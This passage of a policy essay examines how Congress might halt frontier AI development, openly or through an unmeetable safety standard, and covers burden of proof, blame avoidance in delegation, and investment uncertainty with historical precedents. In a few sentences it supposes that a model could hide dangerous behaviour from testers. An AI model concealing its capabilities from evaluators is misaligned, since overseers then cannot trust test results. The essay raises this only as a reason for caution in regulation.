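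Finally, Congress might not foresee the halt. Members could vote for the standard in the sincere belief that good companies will meet it within months, and then find that none does. That vote would be honest, but the agency should tell Congress once it realises that nobody can pass. If Congress then keeps the law, it has chosen the halt knowingly. A statute can make it more likely that Congress is told by requiring the agency to report after a year on how many developers applied, how many passed and why the others failed.

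Legislators can less plausibly plead ignorance in late 2026 than they could a few years earlier, because OpenAI has publicly admitted the limits of its own safety evidence. A legislator who votes for a strict burden of proof without asking whether anyone can meet it has chosen not to find out.

Members of Congress will also differ in what they expect a statute to do, so it makes most sense to judge the people who knew most about its likely effects, usually the sponsors and the officials who advised them, by what they told everyone else.

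### Whether the halt is only a side effect

Sponsors could say in their defense that they want safety and merely foresee a halt. Many philosophers think this distinction matters. In a standard example, one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, and another kills civilians to terrify the population. If the civilians survived, the first pilot would be glad, but the second would consider his mission a failure.

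A similar question can reveal what a legislator wants from a safety standard. If a developer met it next month, would the legislator welcome that or try to make the standard stricter? She could answer insincerely, so her choices about the bill are better evidence. A sponsor who wants safety should be willing to write that the agency "shall approve" any model that meets the standard. A sponsor who wants a halt has reason to prefer "may approve", although so might someone who simply distrusts the tests.

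Foreseeing a halt without intending it does not excuse concealing it. A surgeon who knows that removing a tumour will leave the patient without the use of a hand must say so beforehand, even though she does not intend the loss. Intending a halt is also not wrong in itself. Someone who supports an open pause intends to stop development as a means to safety, and can say so without embarrassment.

### Supporting one rule for different reasons

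Another defence is that legislators need not agree on why they support a bill. When people reach the same conclusion for different reasons, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement. People can agree to protect endangered species even if some care about the animals themselves, others about the animals' usefulness to humans and others about God's creation. Sunstein thinks such agreements let people who disagree deeply live together, partly because nobody has to defeat anyone else's beliefs.

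Legislators could support an AI safety standard for different reasons. One might worry about biological weapons, another about the loss of human control and a third about reckless companies. All three could vote for the same burden of proof, each knowing what it would do.

The defence fails if the legislators disagree about what they are enacting. Suppose two of them vote for the same wording, one because she expects the standard to stop frontier training for a decade, the other because she expects companies to meet it by summer. Sunstein's argument allows legislators to stay silent about their deep reasons, which colleagues can vote without knowing, but it gives much less support to silence about the bill's main practical effect.

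### Whether "prove it safe" means a ban

Legislators may also be able to defend the burden of proof as a principle in its own right, whatever happens when an agency applies it. Wasil and colleagues note that it is already common in mature high-risk industries. It was therefore not invented to disguise an AI ban, and sponsors can endorse it openly.

Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, made an early case for requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. At the time, some people working on tests for dangerous AI assumed that a model was safe unless independent testers found evidence of danger. The post gave three main reasons for putting the burden on developers instead. The possible harm, up to the permanent loss of human control, was far greater than the benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Tests might miss many dangers, especially if a model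 hid them. Developers would also have more money, expertise and access to their models than any outside auditor.

One reader commented that if people think AI development should be banned, they should say so. Akash answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The reader replied that the requirement would amount to a ban, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The reader thought a burden of proof would make sense if some kinds of model were known to be safe and developers only had to show they were building one of them. If regulators did not enforce the rule literally, the reader expected them to demand something unrelated to safety, such as a 6,000-page filing that only large companies could produce, or proof that a model would never output a racial slur.

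The post partly answers the complaint about honesty. A footnote says that there were no concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and that developers should err on the side of caution until there were. Anyone who read the footnote would have understood that the proposal could stop development. But the headline demand did not make this plain, and the commenter was right that a policymaker could support the demand without realising this.

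Another reader proposed a "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggests something conclusive. This reader expected that in practice a company would report how hard it had looked for dangerous behaviour and that it had found none. Such a rule would probably not halt development, since a well-funded developer can always do more testing. It would also fall far short of what Akash wanted, because a model might hide the behaviour that testers were looking for. The two words sound similar in a speech, but replacing "proof" with "evidence" could turn a bill that might stop the industry into one that only adds to its costs.

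In a separate online debate, one participant argued that under a pause, developers have to show that AI in general can be safe, whereas under a regulator like the FDA, they have to show that a particular model is safe. Another replied that under any realistic pause, a developer with good evidence about its own model could apply to proceed. If the law forbids training until a regulator approves it, a pause with exceptions and a licensing system differ mostly in wording.

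That is largely correct about legal structure, but the wording affects what voters understand. To most people, "pause" suggests that work will stop, and "licensing" suggests that companies will get licences. A sponsor who expects refusals should say so. Comparisons with other industries need similar care. For instance, a sponsor who promises to hold AI to the standard of aircraft software should add that regulators certified that software without statistical proof.

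### When an open pause misleads

Congress can openly halt AI development and still mislead people about how long the halt will last, whom it affects or why Congress wants it. The most likely deception is to call a halt temporary when its sponsors do not expect it to end. They could require a condition to be met before the halt ends that they believe nobody can meet, such as a guarantee that AI will never cause a catastrophe. This is the same deception as presenting an impossible safety standard as achievable. Congress could also enact a one-year pause and keep renewing it, as it has with the annual funding rider that blocks clinical trials of gene-edited embryos. Repeated renewal isn't dishonest if each Congress reconsiders the question, but it is if the sponsors said the first pause would last one year while planning for it to last twenty.

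The pending bills state their conditions fairly openly, but a supporter could still describe them misleadingly. The safety standard that follows the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could keep new frontier models from the public for much longer than the pause itself, so calling the bill a modest delay could mislead people. Presenting Sanders's data center bill purely as a safety measure would leave out much of its purpose.

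Supporters of a pause can also hide who benefits from it. Suppose the pause limits computation to just above the amount that the leading company has already used. The company can keep selling its best model while the law stops its rivals from building a better one. Supporters may have a good safety reason for that limit, but if they chose it to protect the company, calling it a safety measure is a pretence. An exemption for secret military projects would also be deceptive if sponsors told the public that all frontier training had stopped. A pause would be deceptive too if its limit were so high that no developer planned to reach it for years, because politicians could take credit for a halt while developers carried on as planned.

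Sponsors of a temporary pause can show good faith by stating in advance what evidence would persuade them to vote to end it. Some may believe that no evidence could be enough because no one should ever build frontier AI systems. They can defend that position openly, but they should then call the measure a permanent ban.

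## Keeping legislators answerable: delegation and blame

A legislator who says openly that an AI bill is a ban can expect opponents to quote her at the next election. If an agency imposes the halt instead, she can vote for safety and later complain about what the agency did. Her constituents can hold her responsible only if they connect the halt to her vote. A safety standard makes that connection harder to see, because officials set the limit, reviewers apply it and developers fail to meet it.

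### Why legislators hand over hard choices

Legislators also have good reasons to delegate. Few members of Congress could judge a safety case, and an agency can revise a test without waiting for both chambers to agree. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, surveyed explanations for why legislators set up agencies instead of writing rules themselves and leaving courts to enforce them. Legislators may believe that agencies work better, favour administrators for ideological reasons, or be unsure how regulation will work out. They may also want to escape the burdens of regulating directly, including the political ones. Fiorina did not firmly conclude which explanation was right.

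A little algebra shows when a legislator gains by shifting responsibility. Suppose a rule would win her *b* votes from people it helps and lose her *c* votes from people it hurts. If Congress writes the rule, her net gain is *b* − *c*. If an agency writes it, she keeps only a fraction β of the credit and a fraction γ of the blame, so her net gain is β*b* − γ*c*. She does better by delegating when

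(1 − γ)*c* > (1 − β)*b*,

which means that she escapes more blame than she gives up in credit.

For example, if a halt wins a legislator 4,000 votes and loses her 10,000, she is down 6,000 if she votes for it directly. If delegation leaves her half the credit and a fifth of the blame, she gains 2,000 votes, loses 2,000 and breaks even. With a popular rule that wins 10,000 votes and loses 4,000, she gains 6,000 by writing it herself and only 4,200 by delegating. A successful AI halt may resemble the first case, because voters never see the catastrophe it prevents but do see the lost jobs and investment. But the numbers differ between legislators. Senator Sanders has put his name to a ban and presumably expects his voters to approve.

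Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, gives a reason to expect *c* to be large. He argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Their strategies include keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and "jumping on the bandwagon" once one side is clearly winning. A committee chair can keep the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act off the agenda by never scheduling a vote. Members can pass the buck by telling an agency to ensure safety, then make a scapegoat of its director when she refuses every model.

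According to Weaver, politicians will even give up decisions that could earn them credit. In 1972, for instance, Congress tied Social Security pensions to inflation, although members had enjoyed voting for each increase.

### Schoenbrod's charge

The law professor David Schoenbrod considers such delegation an abuse of voters. His best-known attack on it is the 1993 book *Power Without Responsibility*. He had earlier litigated for an environmental group, as Ginsburg mentions in *Delegation Running Riot*, so he was not simply hostile to regulation. In *Delegation and Democracy*, Schoenbrod (1999) argues that representative democracy works only if elected members take personal responsibility for the key decisions about how much government does.

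The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares delegation to deficit spending, which lets legislators take credit for a programme now and leave someone else to raise the taxes later. Legislators who delegate can take credit for the benefits a statute promises, leave an agency to issue the rules that impose the costs, and then criticise the agency for burdening their constituents.

Delegation can let legislators avoid blame whatever the executive decides. The Cato Institute's *Restoring Representative Government* gives the example of a law that lets the President impose tariffs against unfair foreign competition. Members of Congress can take credit for protecting producers, then blame the President both for higher prices and for any unfair competition he fails to stop. A vague AI safety law would offer the same protection, because members could attack the agency for refusing useful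 models and, after an accident, for approving a dangerous one.

Schoenbrod (2020) acknowledges that his earlier work played down Congress's need to delegate. Congress could not realistically review every safety case, so the charge that delegation lets legislators avoid blame is more persuasive when they delegate the decision to stop an industry than when they delegate decisions about particular models.

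### Presidents, agencies and the cost of control

Another law professor, Jerry Mashaw, had defended delegation in *Prodelegation* (1985), arguing that voters can hold the President responsible for what agencies do. A President answers to the whole country, while each member of Congress answers to one state or district. Voters who want stricter or looser regulation can choose a President who promises it, and if the statutes are broad, the new administration can change course without waiting for Congress. Voters can also punish a legislator for voting to delegate, since that vote is public.

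This is a reasonable defence of ordinary regulation, but it has weaknesses when applied to an AI halt. A voter casts one vote for President and must use it to express a view on AI, taxes, war and everything else. President Trump can't run again, so voters who dislike his administration's AI decisions can punish only his party. If Congress gave the power to an independent agency, the President too could plausibly deny responsibility.

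Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, dispute the claim that Congress delegates simply to avoid difficult choices. They compare Congress with a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise, and gives members opportunities to trade favours. Delegating avoids those drawbacks, but the agency may depart from what Congress wanted, and correcting it may take a new law. On this theory, legislators delegate until the drawbacks of delegating balance those of writing the details themselves.

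They tested the theory on 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that gave the executive discretion, then reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of restriction the law contained. The score is

*d* = *r* × (1 − *k*/14),

where *r* is the share of provisions that delegate and *k* is the number of kinds of restriction. If half of a law's provisions delegate power and it contains seven kinds of restriction, its score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

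The average score was only 18%, and 25 of the laws delegated nothing. Congress gave the executive about four percentage points less discretion when different parties controlled the two branches, and more discretion on complex subjects. It wrote detailed laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, although all three are contentious. Epstein and O'Halloran take this as evidence against Schoenbrod's account.

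The evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of those detailed laws cut taxes or raised benefits, and a legislator who wants credit would keep such decisions. Other detailed laws, such as the 1968 tax increase, are harder to explain this way. The score also counts every provision equally. If a bill had 40 provisions on staffing, grants and reports and one that let an agency refuse every frontier model, it would score as delegating very little, even though that one provision could stop the industry.

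The theory makes two conflicting predictions about AI in 2027. A Democratic Congress should be reluctant to give the Trump administration discretion, so it should prefer an open pause or a tightly written standard. But AI is technically complex, which should make Congress more willing to delegate. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss airline safety, where officials get little credit when planes fly safely and intense scrutiny when one crashes. Congress therefore readily leaves the details to an agency. AI safety offers similarly poor political rewards, but Congress and the President both want fewer plane crashes, while they may disagree about whether AI development should stop at all.

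Congress can also monitor an agency after delegating to it. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, treats delegation as a political problem rather than a constitutional one. He and Thomas Schwartz had earlier described "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators save effort by waiting for affected groups to complain. An AI developer would complain as soon as the agency refused its model. People whom an approved model might harm would have little reason to complain until it harmed them. Legislators who relied on complaints would therefore hear far more about an agency that was too strict than about one that was too lenient.

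### Whether people blame the person who delegated

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested in a laboratory whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. They put people in groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give herself and the second player nine each and the other two players one each. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. The other two players had no say in the division, but they had a chance to punish either of the first two.

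Delegation shifted much of the blame to the second player. If he chose the unfair split, receivers punished him more than the first player, who had let him choose. First players who made the unfair choice themselves fared worse than those who delegated the choice. Bartling and Fischbacher conclude that avoiding punishment can be a strong motive for delegating.

They also propose measuring a person's responsibility by how much her choice raised the chance of the unfair result. By this measure, Congress would bear almost all the responsibility for an AI halt caused by a standard nobody could meet. The standard would make refusals practically certain before the agency opened its first application, so the officials who issued them would add almost nothing to the chance of a halt.

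But people don't always reason this way. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) changed the game so that the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers still punished dictators less for acting through an intermediary, and punished the powerless intermediary more than when the dictator chose directly. They did not add this extra punishment when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the splits.

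This is the closest experimental parallel to an agency that must apply an unmeetable standard. Voters might blame the agency for the halt even though Congress had left it no way to approve anyone. But the random draw suggests that an agency may attract less blame if it only runs a fixed test and publishes the score. An agency that weighs evidence and picks reasons for each refusal appears to be making a choice.

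Delegation can also change how people treat others. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People who would not have kept all the money themselves could hire an agent who kept it for them. A halt is not selfish in the same way, since its supporters may want to protect everyone, but the experiments still suggest that legislators may accept more harm to workers and patients if an agency imposes it.

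Blame-shifting can also fail if people notice it. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, found that recipients of an unfair decision punished more when a spokesperson rather than the decision maker announced it. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the decision was necessary, and recipients seemed to take the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A senator who expresses regret over the agency's refusals might get a similar reaction.

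James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) ran an online survey experiment on poorly maintained streets in England. They randomly divided about 1,000 people into four groups. One group was told nothing about who managed street maintenance. Each of the other three was told that one of the following managed it: local politicians, a unit inside the council or a private contractor. People blamed the politicians less when told that a contractor was in charge than when told that politicians were or when told nothing. If the pattern holds for AI, legislators could escape some blame by leaving safety decisions to private auditors.

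*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (2015) examines how shifting blame relates to keeping control. The question matters for legislation because Congress can approve an agency's leaders, cut its budget and change its powers. A member who keeps these controls has a weaker excuse for what the agency does, provided voters know she has them.

Laboratory games show that some people shift blame in this way when they know exactly who chose what. Real voters usually know much less. They also can't punish an agency official directly, so they might punish a politician or nobody. In an election, a rival has a strong incentive to remind them how the incumbent voted. A survey such as the one on streets can isolate the effect of one sentence about who is in charge, but its respondents read a short description without the months of advertising from both sides that voters hear.

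*Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) points out that voters do not seem to punish governments systematically for cutting welfare benefits, although governments use many strategies to avoid blame for the cuts. Perhaps those strategies work, and a government that made the cuts openly would have lost votes. Or politicians may overestimate the danger, in which case a member of Congress would risk less than she fears by voting openly for a halt.

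### Military base closures

Congress delegated decisions about closing American military bases while keeping a fixed opportunity to object. By the late 1980s the country had more bases than it needed, but each closure threatened jobs in some member's district. Members had protected their own bases so effectively that the Pentagon had closed no major base for about a decade. Congress set up an independent commission in 1988 and revised the process in 1990.

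Under the 1990 law, the Defense Department published its selection criteria and proposed a list of closures. The commission held public hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The President then had to accept or reject the list as a whole. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, and it too could reject only the entire list. If Congress did nothing, the closures went ahead.

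Congress never blocked a list of base closures. The House rejected resolutions to disapprove that year's list by 381 votes to 43 in 1989 and by 324 to 85 in 2005, the most recent round. The government closed more than 350 installations over five rounds. Epstein and O'Halloran mention base closures as an area where Congress delegates because its own procedures produce wasteful results.

Critics could reasonably call the process organised blame avoidance. A member whose district was about to lose a base could defend it at the hearings, vote against the list and tell constituents that she had fought for them, all while knowing that the list would survive. Her vote was on the record, but it was little evidence of whether she wanted the closures.

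But members of Congress voted openly on the main decision, which was to create a process for closing bases, and left the commission to choose which ones. When the Pentagon asked for further rounds in the 2010s, Congress refused, so members kept control over whether the process would run at all.

An AI law that followed this model would have Congress vote openly on whether to halt frontier training, then let an agency decide which training runs were covered. A safety standard that nobody can meet reverses this if Congress sets the details of applications and hearings but lets an agency decide whether the industry stops. The comparison is limited because most members agreed that the country had too many bases and disagreed mainly about whose to close, while Congress has not agreed that frontier AI should stop.

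### Who would take the blame for an AI halt

If an open pause reduced growth, opponents would blame the members who voted for it and could easily support the accusation with the recorded vote. Under a de facto halt, members could say that the agency had misread the law, while the agency could say that developers had failed to prove their models safe. The members' defence might not last long, because developers would have the money and motive to tell voters about the original vote. Voters would also struggle to judge how much the halt had reduced growth, because existing models would stay in use and nobody could observe the economy without the halt.

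After a catastrophe, blame could fall differently. If the catastrophe came from a model the agency had approved, investigators would examine the approval first. Members of Congress could say they had demanded proof of safety, even if they had also pressed the agency to approve models faster. If it came from a model trained below the computing limit in an open pause, voters could fairly ask Congress why it had chosen that limit. If Congress had never passed a law, members who kept a bill from reaching a vote might suffer the least political damage, because voters would have no roll call to consult.

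If a foreign model caused the catastrophe during an American halt, opponents would accuse the halt's supporters of letting a less careful country take the lead. Supporters might answer that American developers would have made a similar mistake sooner. Neither side could prove its case, and members who had voted for an open pause would find it hardest to avoid the argument.

An agency's officials have reason to refuse doubtful models because they will take the blame for an accident, while legislators who hear complaints from developers have reason to demand approvals. If the legislators apply that pressure privately, the agency may loosen its standard without voters learning who asked for the change. A statute could require the agency to publish any communication from a member of Congress about a pending application.

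### Votes and reports that restore responsibility

A recorded vote on final passage helps only if voters can tell what it was about. Congressional leaders sometimes put controversial measures into a large defence or spending bill, which lets members say they voted for soldiers' pay. Leaders could instead hold a separate recorded vote on the finding that training above the threshold will stop until a developer meets the standard. A member could still oppose the finding and then vote for the whole bill, but she could no longer claim she had not expected a halt. Under the Constitution, one-fifth of the members present in either chamber can require a recorded vote, so a fairly small group could force their colleagues to take a public position.

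Congress seems much more willing to require reports from agencies than to commit itself to a vote. In the laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied, 55% contained reporting requirements, while only 12% required Congress to approve an agency's decisions before they took effect. But a report does little if nobody reads it. An AI agency's report should state plainly whether any developer could have met the standard with existing methods, and the head of the agency should sign that answer. If nobody could have met it, Congress should then have to vote on whether to keep the standard.

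The design of that vote determines who can avoid responsibility. Members who favour the halt can keep it in place without voting if it continues until Congress ends it, and members who oppose it can let it lapse without voting if it ends unless Congress renews it. The rules should therefore let any member bring the question to the floor by a fixed date, with no committee able to block it. Either chamber could still change those rules to avoid the vote, but its members would have to do so in public.

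An agency that discovered a serious danger might need to act before Congress could meet. The statute could let it halt all frontier training for 90 days and require Congress to vote within that time on whether to extend the halt. The agency would be responsible for the emergency halt and Congress for any extension.

The timing of the vote also matters. If Congress votes on a halt in the spring of an election year, voters can take the result into account in November. A vote in the weeks after the election would provide the least accountability, because members who had lost or were retiring would still vote, and the rest would not face voters for another two years or more.

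## Giving investors and researchers a rule they can plan by

A company building a data center has to guess government policy several years ahead. It spends most of the money before the building earns anything, and cannot recover much of it if the government then forbids the work. Researchers make similar commitments when they choose a doctoral subject or hire a laboratory team. Any halt will block some work that these people wanted to do, but if they are also unsure what the rule is or how long it will last, they may put off work that the government would have allowed. The drafter of a halt can remove much of this uncertainty.

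### Why doubt delays spending

In 1983 the economist Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained why a company may put off a profitable investment if it cannot undo it and expects to learn something important soon. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat the chance to invest as an option with its own value, which the company gives up when it invests.

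Suppose a company can invest 100 now in an AI project. In a year the project returns 200 if the government grants licences to train frontier models, or 40 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. If it invests today, its expected return is 120, which is worth 120/1.1, or about 109, today. Subtracting the cost leaves about 9.

The company could instead wait a year to learn the rule. It spends nothing if the government refuses licences. If the government grants them, the company spends 100 and collects 200 a year later, a profit worth about 82 when it invests. That outcome has an even chance and is a year away, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 82/1.1, or about 37, today. Investing now would be profitable on average, but waiting is worth four times as much.

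Bernanke showed that the decision depends mainly on how bad the bad outcome is. In this example, a one-unit increase in the return under refusal favours investing today 11 times as much as the same increase under a licence. A company that waits can still collect most of the good outcome later, but it can avoid the bad one only by waiting. The company would invest at once only if the project returned about 102 even without a licence, slightly more than it cost.

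A halt deters less investment if developers can keep running existing models on the chips they have bought. If the law also stopped them from running those models, the chips would be worth far less, and fewer companies would buy them while such a law was possible.

The example also assumes that the opportunity will still be there in a year, which AI developers may doubt because they are racing each other. If a year's delay cut the return under a licence from 200 to less than 132, the company would do better to invest at once. So a developer that expects to lose more than about a third of its return to faster rivals by waiting will invest now, despite the uncertainty about the licence.

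### The cost of a ban and the cost of not knowing

The same figures can show how much a company loses because the government might forbid its project, and how much it loses because it doesn't yet know whether that will happen.

| What the company faces | Value of the project today |
|---|---|
| A certain licence | 82 |
| A certain licence after a pause of exactly three years | 61 |
| Even odds, with the answer today | 41 |
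| Even odds, with the answer in a year, if the company can wait | 37 |
| Even odds, with the answer in a year, if the company must invest today | 9 |
| A certain refusal | 0 |

An even chance of refusal takes 41 off the project's value even if the company learns the answer immediately, so that loss comes from the possible ban itself. Waiting a year for the answer costs only another 4, but having to commit without it costs 32. Doubt is therefore a serious problem only for a company that can't wait.

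On these figures, a pause of known length would have to last more than eight years before the project was worth less than 37, its value to a company that waits a year for a decision with even odds of a licence. This is partly because the pause ends in a licence, while the company facing even odds has a 50% chance of being refused permanently. The comparison also assumes that the project would be just as profitable after the pause, which is a generous assumption for AI.

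### How companies have responded to doubtful rules

Studies of other industries broadly support the theory, though most have trouble separating the effect of uncertainty from other causes. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared the capital spending of American companies with an index of policy uncertainty drawn from news coverage. Companies invested less when the index was high. The relationship was significantly stronger for companies that could not easily reverse their investments, as the theory predicts, and for those that depended on government spending.

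The effects look large. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, reports average delays of two years and a fall of as much as a third in corporate investment around the 2008 financial crisis. Companies cut investment in a financial crisis for many reasons besides policy, though. Gulen and Ion controlled for general economic uncertainty, but an index for the whole economy still can't show how companies respond to doubt about one rule.

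A dispute over air pollution allowed a closer comparison. In 2005 the EPA announced that from 2010 coal plants in eastern states would have to surrender two permits, instead of one, for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, so their plants had to wait until December 2008 to learn whether it would. The court exempted only Minnesota. Dorsey's *Waiting on the Courts* (2017), an early draft of a study of the dispute, describes a sample of 1,161 coal-fired units, 81 of them in those three states.

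Dorsey (2019), in *Waiting for the Courts*, found that the plants with a lower chance of falling under the rule cut their pollution by 13% less on average. They were slower to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulfur from exhaust, and relied more on permits and low-sulfur coal, which they could stop buying at any time. Many installed scrubbers once the court had ruled, and the delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance. Not all of this was due to uncertainty, because a plant with a good chance of escaping the rule had less reason to buy a scrubber even if it could not wait for the ruling.

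The result is awkward for supporters of a safety standard because the scrubbers were the means of complying with the rule. Supporters hope a strict standard will draw money into safety research, as car emission limits drew money into catalytic converters. But a developer may not want to spend heavily on tools for reading a model's internals if it doesn't know whether the agency will accept the results or whether the rule will survive in court. It might prefer measures it can easily reverse, such as renting computing power and training models just below the threshold.

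Earlier certainty does not always benefit the public, though. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, studied a rule on toxic emissions that power companies at one point gave only a 43% chance of taking effect. They estimated that settling the matter early would have raised profits by $1.39 billion but also raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. If plants had been unlikely to close, early certainty would have reduced pollution instead.

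### What slow approval costs

When a regulator approves products one by one, the company that goes first may bear most of the uncertainty. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later competitors. She estimated that this delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market, or $6.7 million of an average $94 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*.

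Small companies seem to avoid going first. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports Stern's estimate that financially constrained companies were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. An AI safety standard could deter small companies more strongly, because the first developer to submit a safety case would in effect pay to teach the agency how to judge one, and only a few companies could afford that.

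Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines. An agency can publish guidelines without lowering its standard if it knows what evidence it wants, but an AI agency may not know that at first.

Review also holds back innovation, however clear its rules are. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when the FDA eased its requirements for some devices. Companies, especially small and inexperienced ones, produced more and better technologies, and serious injuries did not rise. Rogers thinks technical standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review. Relying on them would be less reassuring for frontier AI, because no company could pay the damages for a global catastrophe.

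The length of a review also affects investment. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops which found that companies suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years. It also cites a study of new food ingredients, which many countries take 12 to 18 months to review. Products that went through such a review returned 21.3% a year on average, within the 15% to 25% that companies usually aim for. Investors apparently tolerate a fairly slow review if they can predict how long it will take.

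### The offshore wind halt of 2025

A government can announce a halt openly and still leave companies with little to plan by. On 20 January 2025, President Trump closed federal waters to new wind leases and told agencies to stop approving wind projects until they had completed a review, for which he set no deadline.

In April the Interior Department went further and stopped work on Empire Wind, a project off New York that already had its permits and was about 30% complete. Its Norwegian developer, Equinor, said the stoppage was costing up to $50 million a week. The department let work resume after about a month. In August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete, and a federal judge let the developers restart a month later. In December another judge struck down the freeze on approvals because the agencies had not given adequate reasons. Two weeks later the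 department suspended five projects under construction, this time citing national security. Judges later let all five resume.

The freeze on new approvals was obvious, and a company that had not yet spent much could put its money elsewhere. The orders to stop work, by contrast, hurt companies that had waited for permission before building, which is the right approach according to investment theory. Investors now have to consider that a federal permit might not protect a half-built project, and this could raise the cost of finance in any industry that needs such permits.

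Legislators drafting an AI halt face the same choice about work already under way. Sanders's data center bill would stop construction at sites that builders had already started. Exempting those sites would be easier to plan around and fairer to companies that had relied on the old law. But Congress would probably debate the bill for months, and the exemption would give every developer a reason to start as much as it could before the deadline. Legislators can weaken that incentive by exempting only projects that began before the bill was introduced.

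### AI investors after the June 2026 controls

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models tested, on a small scale, how AI investors respond when the government restricts a product without warning. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Finance News Network's *US Curbs Anthropic AI, Shakes Sector*. The company believed the order was based on one narrow method of getting around a model's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic was right, the government had briefly held one company to a standard no developer could meet, and other developers could not tell whether they would be next.

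Investors seem to have taken this calmly. AI shares had a strong day on Wall Street as the news came out. Bitcoinist's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Market Falls After US Directive Forces Model Shutdown* reported that a contract tracking the expected value of Anthropic's shares fell 3.7%, but this is weak evidence because traders had only about $8.6 million at stake in it. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described the company's planned share offering, then worth nearly $1 trillion, as harder to sell with a key product off the market. By October the offering could have valued the company at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

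AI investors may still care about regulation. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and investors may have expected this from the start. The industry was also growing so fast that the overall rise could have hidden a real loss of confidence. A three-year restriction would test investors much harder.

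Anthropic treated the episode as a continuing risk. In its prospectus, the document it prepared for potential shareholders, it warned that similar government actions could happen again and could damage its reputation however they turned out, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies have legal reasons to mention every risk they can think of, and this prospectus also raised the possibility of existential risks to humanity, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic thought new restrictions were possible, but not how likely it thought they were.

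After OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post on X quoted by CNA that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the idea of the government "picking the customers". A published test would have met that objection even if it had been harder to pass.

### Researchers and the stem cell limits

Researchers have less money at risk than data center builders but may have more trouble waiting. A doctoral student has a few years to produce results, and a laboratory that loses its grant may have to lay off people it spent years training.

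On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The rule was clear, and private money could still pay for work on new lines. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) nevertheless estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* that American research in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery relied on researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad.

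Because the limits stayed in force until 2009, the recovery suggests that part of the early fall came from surprise and reorganisation rather than the limits themselves. In an earlier draft, Furman and colleagues point out that nobody had anticipated the form the policy took. They add that it allowed the first federal funding for this research, so in one respect it was more generous than what came before. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to step in. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

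A halt to frontier AI would be harder to get around than the stem cell policy, which withheld only one source of money. A training ban would apply no matter who paid. But it could divide researchers in a similar way. Those at large companies or with colleagues abroad would find other AI work more easily than a student at a small university whose project needed a model the law now covered.

### The pause on virus experiments

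In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It announced that the pause would last until officials had adopted a new policy on such research, but gave no date. The new policy came in December 2017 and replaced the pause with a case-by-case review of proposed experiments, so researchers went from an open halt to something closer to a safety standard.

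Many researchers found it hardest to tell whether the pause covered their work. To test treatments for MERS, for example, scientists wanted a version of the virus that could infect ordinary mice, which the natural virus cannot. Adapting it to mice made it more dangerous to a mammal, though not necessarily to people. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The exemptions saved useful work, but scientists could not have known from the announcement which projects would get them.

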